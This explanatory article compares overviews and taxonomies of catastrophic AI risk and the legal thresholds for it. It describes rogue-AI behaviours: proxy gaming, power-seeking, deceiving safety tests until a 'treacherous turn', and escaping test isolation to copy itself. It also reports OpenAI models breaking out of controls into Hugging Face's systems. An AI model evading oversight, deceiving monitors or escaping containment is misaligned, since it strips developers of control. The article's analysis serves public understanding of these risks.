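# Overviews of catastrophic AI risk: how they classify the dangers and how well they explain them to the public

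## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and what is a taxonomy of such risks for?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The term covers very different dangers. A terrorist might get a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, a system might escape its makers' control, or an economy might gradually stop needing human workers. Since 2015, researchers, governments and AI companies have published overviews that sort such dangers into a few groups. The 2023 overview from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has four groups. Others have two, three or six, and often divide the dangers differently.

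### How big is a catastrophe?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, borrows a definition from the governance researchers Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who describe widespread and significant harm, such as "several million fatalities". Existential risk is a narrower category. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Chin defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a collapse from which people never recover. Every existential risk is therefore catastrophic, but a pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic without being existential.

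Lawmakers and companies needed firmer numerical thresholds, and they chose very different ones. California set its threshold in Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*. New York adopted the same threshold in the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a similar threshold, in keeping with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two thresholds. The higher one is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, and the lower one is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published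 to show how its practices fit the new laws.

| Where the line is | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | several million deaths | no figure |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* ("severe harm") | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| California, New York, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 deaths (the two states also count serious injuries) | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
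| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | dozens of casualties | billions of dollars |

Chin's example is tens of thousands of times larger than the American legal threshold. If a model gave expert help with a nerve agent that killed 200 people, the deaths would count as a catastrophe under California law, would probably fall short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*, and would be far too few to meet Chin's standard.

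The legal threshold also changed during drafting. In an earlier New York State Senate text, "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The threshold was more than 100 in a California State Assembly analysis of one version of SB 53, and more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. OpenAI's figures may change too. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

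The different consequences of crossing each threshold explain part of the gap. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, while its other safety work deals with smaller harms. SB 53's low threshold is easier to accept because the law mostly requires developers to assess risks, publish their methods and report incidents, which is mainly paperwork.

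The kind of harm matters as well as the amount. In California and New York the deaths or damage must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
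- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A slow loss of livelihoods across a continent would not count, however many people it killed. Chin's definition has room for it.

### The main kinds of danger

Misuse, which some overviews call malicious use, is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or the interaction of many actors, with no single culprit or fault.

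These four terms can describe different parts of the same risk. Misalignment is a possible cause of loss of control, and OpenAI links them this way. But gradual loss of control does not require a misaligned system. In Chin's version, capable AI spreads because it is useful, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them without the means to live or much say over their lives.

Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for the gradual kind. One large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading programs, and American stock indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash would illustrate structural risk just as well, which suggests that one case can easily fit two categories.

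(A warning about words: some authors say "systemic" where others say "structural". In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* a "systemic" risk is any risk that the Californian or European rules cover, including plain misuse.)

### Hazard, event, consequence, pathway

A pan of oil on a lit stove shows how the parts of a risk fit together. The hot oil is the hazard, a potential source of harm. The fire is the event, and the burnt kitchen is the consequence. The pathway is the whole chain, in which the cook goes to answer the phone, the oil overheats and catches fire, the flames reach the curtains, the smoke alarm has no battery, and the kitchen burns. The practical reason for writing the chain down is to see where it can be broken. A lid within reach would have broken it early, and a working alarm might have broken it later.

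Chin takes this vocabulary from international standards on risk management and medical devices and applies it to AI. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin calls the capability a hazard because it can serve either medical research or an attack, but concedes that the label is partly a matter of judgement.

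The vocabulary fits some dangers badly. If a race to build AI leads to war, for example, the hazard in Chin's model is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", and the event could be almost anything.

### From category to incident

A list of risks just names them, as Chin's does with six: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin chose these because people often discuss them and they differ from one another in useful ways, and does not present the list as complete.

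A taxonomy adds a rule for dividing risks into categories, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Ideally, the rule puts every new case in exactly one category. A pathway model maps the steps from hazard to harm and usually marks the points where someone could intervene. A scenario presents one such sequence as a story, with actors, places and dates.

Here is loss of control described at five levels, from general to particular. The third and fourth descriptions are invented for illustration.

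1. Category: people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.
2. Mechanism: a model working towards a goal gets past the barriers around it, because they stand between it and the goal.
3. Pathway: a developer tests a model in an isolated environment with some safeguards off; the model finds a flaw in the isolation, reaches the internet, breaks into another organisation's computers and copies itself there; the developer cannot find all the copies.
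4. Scenario: one Friday night in March, a model under test at a small company in Oregon breaks into a hospital group's servers for extra computing power, and patient records go offline in eleven hospitals before anyone at the company reads the alert.
5. Actual incident: during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

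Each step down the scale adds detail but covers less. The incident is solid evidence that models can escape a test and intrude elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about the end of the pathway, where nobody can stop the system, because OpenAI could investigate what its models had done.

Detail also lowers probability, which is easy to forget when a story is convincing. The hospital scenario cannot be more likely than the category that contains it. A pathway model makes the arithmetic visible. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm of a cyberattack pathway as

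E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. If the attack has several phases and needs all of them, P is the product of the chances of each phase, given that the earlier ones worked.

In a hypothetical case with four phases, each with a 50% chance of success, P is 6.25%. With a hundred attempts a year and $10 million in harm per success, the expected annual harm is $62.5 million. If AI raises the chance of success in one phase from 50% to 80%, P rises to 10% and the expected harm to $100 million. AI then accounts for the added $37.5 million, which could not be calculated from the risk's category alone.

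The method soon reaches its limits, though. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. They dropped pathways altogether for AI that automates AI research and proposed watching the rate of AI progress instead, because faster research could worsen many dangers at once.

### What people use a taxonomy for

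Researchers use taxonomies to find gaps and to match dangers with remedies. Chin pairs intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities, and unintentional harm with analyzing past failures.

Where boundaries are drawn also affects who is heard. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which of them the public and politicians treat as experts. They object that many people reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Their argument is about the name of a field, but it seems to apply to risk overviews too, since work on a danger that has no category can easily go unfunded.

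A regulator needs a definition with clear limits that a company's lawyers and, eventually, a court can apply. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York's lawmakers allow 72 hours. Nobody can meet a deadline like that while debating whether an event was "structural", so the legal definitions rely on casualty counts, dollar figures and a short list of crimes. These criteria make a developer's duty clear, but they give a rather odd picture of the danger.

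Companies want categories that they can test for. OpenAI fully tracks a capability under the *Preparedness Framework* only if the risk meets five criteria:

- someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe by the definition above;
- it would be new, meaning that people could not bring it about with the tools of about 2021;
- it would strike at once or be beyond remedy.

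Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The classification affects what safeguards a model needs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the top cybersecurity threshold, the first model the company had placed there, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

But the criteria partly reflect what a company can measure and act on. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a secondary "research" group, so a reader who took the framework as a ranking of dangers would be badly misled. Another developer openly defends such a narrow focus in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), saying it concentrates on cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to avoid spreading its effort over "theoretical risks".

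OpenAI uses different schemes for different audiences. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with regulators in mind, has four categories instead of three. Loss of control has its own category, as does harmful manipulation, which is not a tracked category in the other document.

Teachers and journalists have other needs. A student can remember a few broad groups and use them to organize later reading. A newspaper reader with five minutes may get nothing from "loss of control" unless someone explains how a program on a server could hurt anyone. Chin finds that writing for specialists also mostly warns of extinction in "comparatively vague" terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to it.

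Any of these overviews can be judged by whether its classification is sound and whether it informs non-specialists, meaning readers without training in AI or AI safety, including most journalists and policymakers. A classification is sound if it has a clear rule, leaves out nothing important, and leads different people to put the same case in the same place. An overview could meet either standard and fail the other, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test soundness by having several people sort the same incidents. They have to show non-specialists different explanations, and compare what those readers then understand and believe, to find out what they learn.

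## How does the Center for AI Safety's overview divide the risks?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four groups by cause: people who intend harm, competition that pushes people into causing it, accidents within organisations, and problems in the AI system itself. All three authors were at the Center for AI Safety, which also published the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They mostly wrote for AI researchers, but they wanted this paper to reach a wide audience, so they used pictures, stories and a simplified style.

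They call the four causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, and cite a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Category | Cause | Main dangers | Invented stories | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | intentional | bioterrorism, AI agents released on purpose, persuasion, concentration of power | Bioterrorism | restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
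| AI race | environmental or structural | autonomous weapons, cyberwar, an automated economy, evolutionary pressure | Automated Warfare, Autonomous Economy | safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | accidental | accidents in complex systems, weak safety culture, leaks and theft | Weak Safety Culture | outside teams that hunt for faults, a chief risk officer, better information security |
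| Rogue AIs | internal | proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking, deception | Treacherous Turn | no open-ended tasks for unproven systems, an international off-switch, research on honesty |

Each chapter describes the dangers, usually with historical precedents, then tells a story, makes suggestions and ends with a "positive vision" of a world where the problem is under control. In the vision for the AI race, for example, developers spend years testing one generation of AI before they start on the next, and trust one another enough not to cut corners.

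### Malicious use

The chapter opens with the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo used a poisonous liquid to kill 13 people and seriously injure 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what such a group could do with help from AI.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* bases its argument about biological weapons on the number of people able to make them. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and it treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. By this reasoning, if AI assistants raised the number to 300,000, the risk would be ten times as high. This assumes that the newcomers would be as able as today's experts and as likely to want a pandemic. A novice with a chatbot is probably less able than a virologist, though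 there may be more novices who would try.

The chapter's most striking evidence is a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had produced designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, though somebody would still have had to make the substances.

People could also release dangerous AI agents on purpose. An agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal by itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, someone turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. It gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets.

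Persuasion is a slower danger. A propagandist could use AI to write a different lie for each reader, or a company could exploit people's trust in a chatbot they treat as a friend. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that people would eventually stop agreeing on basic facts and then find it harder to deal with any other risk.

Concentration of power complicates the rest of the chapter, because measures to prevent misuse by citizens can lead to misuse by the state. A government that fears terrorists might restrict AI to a trusted few and closely monitor everyone else. That would make bioterrorism harder, but it would also give a regime the means to stay in power indefinitely, since AI could do the work of millions of officials and, unlike a dictator, would not die. Few overviews for general readers state so openly that their own proposals conflict with one another.

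### AI race

The disasters in this chapter can happen without anyone wanting them. Armies automate because automated enemies are faster than human commanders, and each army that automates gives its rivals a reason to follow. Autonomous weapons also make war politically easier, because fewer soldiers die. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Flash Crash of 2010 as a model for a "flash war" between automated defence systems, though the stock market soon recovered and a bombed city could not.

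They use invented numbers to show why a sensible leader might gamble with everyone's survival. Suppose automation carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and refusing to automate carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If X is how bad the leader thinks extinction would be and L how bad defeat would be, and if automation otherwise guarantees victory, the expected losses are

automate: 0.10 × X

refrain: 0.99 × L

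Automation looks better whenever L is more than about a tenth of X. A leader who sees defeat as the end of the nation could easily believe L is that large. If two rivals each accept an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%.

Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Ford rushed the Pinto into production with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing hurried out the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI also adds pressure to replace workers, because firms that do so will undercut those that don't. People may end up with no reason to learn how anything works, which the overview calls enfeeblement. The overview says that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", but it gives no probability for this or the other three categories.

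The last part of the chapter treats competition as a form of evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. AI systems differ, developers base new models on successful old ones, and some models spread much further than others. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that selection will favour "selfish" AI.

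The overview defines selfishness broadly, as any trait that expands the influence of AI at people's expense, whether or not the system has a motive. A program that puts clerks out of work counts as selfish, and so does a chatbot so charming that its users would protest if the company switched it off. Under that definition, the market quite plausibly selects for selfishness. It doesn't follow that the market selects for systems that would fight to survive, which is the more frightening reading and the one a non-specialist will probably take away.

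### Organizational risks

Accidents have their own chapter because they happen even without a competitive race. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had mostly faded by January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger exploded. Chernobyl was a state project without foreign competitors, and an ill-prepared night shift there mishandled a safety test. In 1979, poor maintenance at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk let anthrax spores escape, killing at least 66 people.

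In the AI example, which is smaller in scale, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

The chapter's theory comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems will have accidents because nobody can foresee how all their parts interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. If accidents are inevitable, an organisation has to stop them from growing, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose two ways to do that.

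One protection is safety culture, in which staff treat safety as a goal of their own work and can report bad news without fear. The other is layered defence, often called the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard has gaps but another safeguard usually covers them. If four safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are independent, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that failures can also be correlated. If one attack defeats all four safeguards for the same reason, the extra layers add almost nothing.

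*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also warns that safety research can backfire. Training a model to please its users makes it less offensive, but also more capable and so more dangerous if misused. The paper therefore calls for companies to show that a method improves safety relative to general ability. It uses the term "safetywashing" for when a company presents an ordinary improvement as a safety measure.

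The chapter relies heavily on anecdotes, and one is doubtful. A former launch officer said that before 1977 the US Air Force set the unlocking codes of its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. Hendrycks and colleagues present this claim as fact, but the headline of the article they cite reports the Air Force's denial.

### Rogue AIs

The chapter on rogue AIs, meaning AIs that pursue goals against human interests, covers what other writers call misalignment and how it could lead to loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the mechanisms it describes are more speculative than those in the earlier chapters.

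Proxy gaming has the best evidence. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something close to it, and the system learns to get the reward in a way they didn't intend. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same three targets repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. A more serious case came from American healthcare, where software used patients' past medical costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software selected fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have.

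Goal drift means that a system's aims change after its developers set them. The proposed mechanism is "intrinsification", in which a means to a goal becomes a goal in itself, much as a person who wanted money to buy things may come to want it for its own sake. The overview gives no example of this happening in an AI system, and the authors call the section their most speculative.

Power-seeking doesn't require a lust for power. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so staying on helps with even that trivial goal. The authors put the general argument in three premises:

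1. People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, and people may still want to use the imperfect ones.
3. Some of the imperfect ones will deliberately seek power over humans.

Someone can easily accept the first two and reject the third, power-seeking, and the experiment that "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" cites to support it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters out of loose objects, although nobody rewarded them for building. This is good evidence that AI systems find useful intermediate goals, but barricading a door in a game is very different from seeking power over people.

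Close monitoring would fail as a safeguard if an AI system deceived the people watching it. Volkswagen programmed its cars to produce low emissions only during tests, and an AI that recognized a safety test could likewise behave well until the test ended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls this change a "treacherous turn". Its examples from real AI systems are modest. In one, a robot hand learned to hover between a camera and a ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. This was another case of proxy gaming, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the system planned to mislead anyone.

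### What a story adds

In the story "Automated Warfare", AI systems give a country's officers better plans than human advisers do, so the officers increasingly rely on them. International tension is rising, and a new weapon cuts the warning time before an attack, so commanders reluctantly let AI systems handle retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that all countries automated less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes. The other side's systems strike back, and the war ends before anyone has worked out what caused it.

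The preceding pages discuss speed, mistrust and automatic retaliation under separate headings. The story adds no new evidence, but it arranges them in a sequence and gives a plausible reason for each step. It also shows where somebody could have interrupted the sequence, most obviously by requiring a human decision before any counterattack.

Still, it names no country, year or person and gives no death toll, so it is closer to a pathway than a full scenario. A real episode a few pages earlier is far more concrete. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer in a bunker near Moscow, saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it false and didn't pass it on. Non-specialists will probably remember Petrov better than the unnamed commanders.

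The overview's Weak Safety Culture story is livelier. A company's chief risk officer warns against training a more powerful model, loses the argument twice, and resigns under an agreement not to criticize the company. The chief executive answers one warning by saying that the officer said the same thing last time and nothing went wrong. Many readers will recognize that kind of meeting from their own work. The overview explains that the Bioterrorism story is vague to avoid giving attackers ideas, which is a good reason.

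### How the categories run together

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the four causes can interact. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to save money on information security, a model leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. Structural pressure causes an organisational failure, which makes malicious use more likely. In another, researchers in a hurry mistake progress in general ability for progress in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, the race intensifies, and there is less time to learn how to control the models. An arms race would also make a later loss of control deadlier, because the system that escaped would already have weapons.

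*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also covers harms that already exist. It argues that AI could make the damage from disinformation, cyberattacks, automation and unequal power bad enough to be irreversible. It therefore calls for broad social measures as well as technical research on controlling AI.

All this makes the overview better at explaining how disasters happen but weaker as a classification. Its conclusion describes the four categories as "proximate", or nearest, causes. The nearest cause of the war in Automated Warfare is a malfunction, but the story appears in the chapter on races. Weak Safety Culture ends with terrorists stealing nuclear and biological secrets, which would ordinarily count as malicious use. The overview seems to sort its chapters by the cause it treats as most important to fix. That is a reasonable way to organize advice, but two careful readers could easily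 classify the same event differently.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) avoids part of the problem by using misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as its main categories and covering race dynamics and accidents in a separate section, along with indifference and unpredictability. This makes sense if a race mainly makes other dangers worse. But it gives the race less prominence, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider the race the most likely route to an existential catastrophe.

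*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, which is also a reason to classify them separately. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Even if researchers learned to make AGI do exactly what its owner wants, a malevolent owner could use it to dominate the world. A single category called "AI risk" would make it harder to see that solving the technical problem would not prevent misuse.

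### The shorter versions

Many people know the overview only from a summary. The one on the Center for AI Safety's website includes the four categories, condensed suggestions and all twelve answers to frequently asked questions. It omits the five stories, the four positive visions and the proposal for an international off-switch. It also leaves out the explanation that the categories stand for four kinds of cause, so they look like a plain list, and it cuts the discussion of how the risks interact to a sentence.

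Some claims changed when they were shortened for the website. According to the paper, CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, deceived other players "for example by omitting information about its plans", but the website's version is that it made false promises and strategically betrayed its allies despite being trained for honesty. Accidents are more likely at organisations without a strong safety culture, according to the paper's summary, but the website attributes the higher risk to organisations that "prioritize profits over safety". That description doesn't fit Chernobyl well, and it blurs the line between organizational risks and the AI race.

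The authors posted much the same text on the forum LessWrong as *Risks from AI Overview Summary*, without the questions and answers. They said they had tried an even shorter summary and found it insufficient. The series *Catastrophic Risks from AI* presented the longer paper itself in instalments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In the textbook version, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks keeps the stories but softens a claim about rogue AI. The paper's abstract describes the risk as the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans", while the textbook refers to systems that "may outperform humans in many tasks". The second wording is easier to defend and makes the danger sound nearer. Four categories with a few mechanisms in each are also easy to teach and test. For example, one review question in the section *Malicious Use* asks for two ways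 that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

Whether people hear the full paper or only the web summary depends partly on chance. The recording on the Center's website is of the full paper. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a recording under the same title, but it covers only the web summary, which has no stories. The Center for AI Safety also published *AI Safety Newsletter 11* for readers with no technical background. It opened with a poll in which 42% of chief executives agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years.

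Press coverage preserved the overview's four labels better than the rest of its content. The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, listed them with a few examples each. FOX6, a local American television station, did much the same in *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes*. Four short names clearly help a classification spread, but readers of this coverage may still not have been able to explain how a rogue AI might hurt anyone.

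### Criticism

Most of the criticism is about evolution. Under the LessWrong summary, one reader called it the wrong frame because evolution depends on mutation and AI systems don't mutate. The reader thought that a faster process was already at work among people, where the clever, the persistent and the power-hungry tend to rise to the top. No author replied there, but the paper partly answers the objection, since Lewontin's conditions require differences between individuals, whatever their source. The paper also responds to the related objection that evolution takes thousands of years, saying that bacteria, fruit flies and software all change much faster.

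In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a more careful case against an earlier paper by Hendrycks on natural selection, which the overview's section on evolution draws on heavily. They find the argument "not compelling as it stands", because a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the forum version, they still credit Hendrycks with a clear and specific account of how things could go wrong, while many predictions of doom give little detail.

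Whether selection makes AIs dangerous depends largely on who does the selecting. Wolves that had to survive in the wild stayed dangerous to people, while those that people bred became dogs. If companies choose which models to keep, they can likewise choose obedient ones. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that competition leaves companies little choice, since a rival will sell the more useful model even if it is harder to control. That claim is about markets and regulation, so the analogy with biology can't establish it. The warning about AI races would hold without the biology, and might well be clearer to a general reader.

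The same LessWrong reader complained that writers on the forum say "AI" when they mean AGI, which leads outsiders to think these writers expect the next chatbot to kill everyone. The complaint also applies to the overview, which uses "AI" for software that picks out patients for extra care, a drone swarm and a superhuman strategist.

### What has dated

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues reassured readers that ChaosGPT was only a warning, because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The best systems can now hack computers, as OpenAI's models showed when they broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes the chapter on rogue AIs look less speculative than its authors thought, though nothing like a takeover followed.

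The overview describes AI that does AI research as a future possibility, with a hypothetical example of 10,000 copies working at a hundred times human speed. This has partly happened, on a smaller scale, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

In one of its answers to common questions, the overview concedes that AI "cannot even drive cars or fold clothes yet" but argues that it could still be dangerous. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. The argument doesn't need the concession, but a reader who notices the outdated claim may trust the rest less. The estimate that 2% of papers at top machine-learning venues bear on safety is also from 2023, yet the Center's website still introduces it with "currently".

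## On what other principles have researchers divided the pathways?

The four causes in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview derive from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), though one of them has changed a good deal. That paper sorted AI systems by what made them dangerous and whether this happened before or after their release. Researchers have since divided the pathways by how powerful the AI is, whom to hold accountable, whether the collapse comes suddenly, and what argument leads people to expect it. The choice of principle largely determines the remedy, because each principle directs attention to different people who could have intervened.

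### When the danger enters, and from where

Yampolskiy's grid has two rows and four columns. The entries here are examples from the paper.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | a saboteur alters the code | a programmer gives the system a badly weighted goal | researchers run an AI program found in an alien signal | a system develops its own goals while improving itself |
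| After release | a hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximizes it | the system misunderstands a spoken command | a cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | a system behaves well for years, then turns on people |

Yampolskiy's environment column covers accidents of nature and software of unknown origin, though he conceded that a flipped bit was very unlikely to make an AI dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the environment category for competition between companies and armies, which has no place in Yampolskiy's grid.

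The grid is most useful to someone deciding when to inspect a system. Checking the code before release might catch a saboteur, but it won't stop someone from hacking the system two years later. The grid also became the starting point for the classification of causes in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that collects risks from many published frameworks.

Yampolskiy cared most about AI that people make dangerous on purpose, because a malicious designer can deliberately include every other kind of fault. Sceptics can argue that an accidental danger may never arise, but that objection doesn't apply to a robot somebody builds to kill. This is a good argument that deliberate design is the hardest danger to defend against, but it is little evidence of how likely that danger is. The paper doesn't estimate how many people would try.

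Release is an unreliable boundary between dangers, because a model can affect the outside world before then. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Yampolskiy noticed a related problem with AI that rewrites itself, and suggested dividing its dangers into those that arise before and after it reaches advanced abilities.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) divides the pathways mainly by the AI's level of ability and by the agent responsible. Narrow AI is good in particular domains. Young AI is slightly better than people and can improve itself, but still has to fight for survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth, or more. The agent responsible may be people who blunder, people who want destruction, people who gamble for profit, the AI itself, an AI and its makers whose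 aims clash, many agents at once, or nobody. In one example, a young AI has turned against its makers but can't yet leave their computers, so it causes a catastrophe to get out.

The full table has eight levels of AI and ten kinds of agency, and more than half of its cells are empty. By filling in the rest, Turchin and Denkenberger found dangers they thought others had neglected, such as bioterrorists with narrow AI, or a world-controlling AI that breaks down late in its development. The AI's level roughly indicates how much time remains to prepare, and the agent indicates whether prevention should target scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI.

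The levels are now out of date, though. In this scheme, AI stays narrow until it starts to improve itself, but today's leading models do a growing share of AI research while people still direct them, so they fall somewhere between narrow and young. The dates are also old, taken from a 2017 survey that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061.

### Who answers for it

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, objected that Yampolskiy's grid assumes a creator with a single intention. If many companies build systems that interact badly, there may be no single intention behind the harm. They therefore divided risks by accountability, using a fault tree, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the outcome to avoid and splits its possible causes with yes-or-no questions, so that every case falls into a category.

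Their starting point is that AI has harmed a whole society. Five questions then lead to six types:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is type 1, diffusion of responsibility. The Flash Crash of 2010 belongs here.
2. If so, did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected". A company might generate hate speech to train a filter, for example, and then accidentally leak it to people who use it.
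3. If they did, did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn that users accept its drafts more often when it makes them nervous, and gradually teach a large part of the population to distrust one another.
4. If they did, did they intend harm? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference, as when a company ignores its own staff's warnings about a profitable product.
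5. If they did, were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

The most developed story, "The Production Web", belongs to type 1. Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that automate fully can undercut the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can run without people. At first everyone gets cheaper goods. But the firms no longer need human workers or customers, and they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. By then people depend on them too heavily to shut them down safely.

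Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. The comparison shows that an industry can resist regulation, but not that it can do without human customers. Oil companies still need them, and Critch and Russell give no example of a human industry that doesn't. They propose oversight of how algorithms interact across the whole economy, with testing somewhat like that for food and drugs, because auditing one company at a time would miss the problem.

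Critch and Russell acknowledge that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number. Their own tree is probably the best of these schemes for identifying whose decision to examine, but two of its branches are awkward.

Some companies foresee a danger, work hard to prevent it and fail. Because they expected a substantial risk and didn't intend harm, they are classified under willful indifference, along with companies that didn't care. This case is not rare, since several leading developers publish policies about catastrophic risks from their own models.

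The other problem is that the questions are about an AI's creators, although criminals often use what somebody else has made. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is delivery-drone software adapted to carry explosives. The people who wrote the software meant no harm, so a literal reading of question 4 would put the attack in an earlier type.

Critch later simplified TASRA's tree for the worst case, in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies these futures by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. TASRA had no branch for an AI's own intention. Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story for each category because people who hear warnings of extinction so often reply "But how?".

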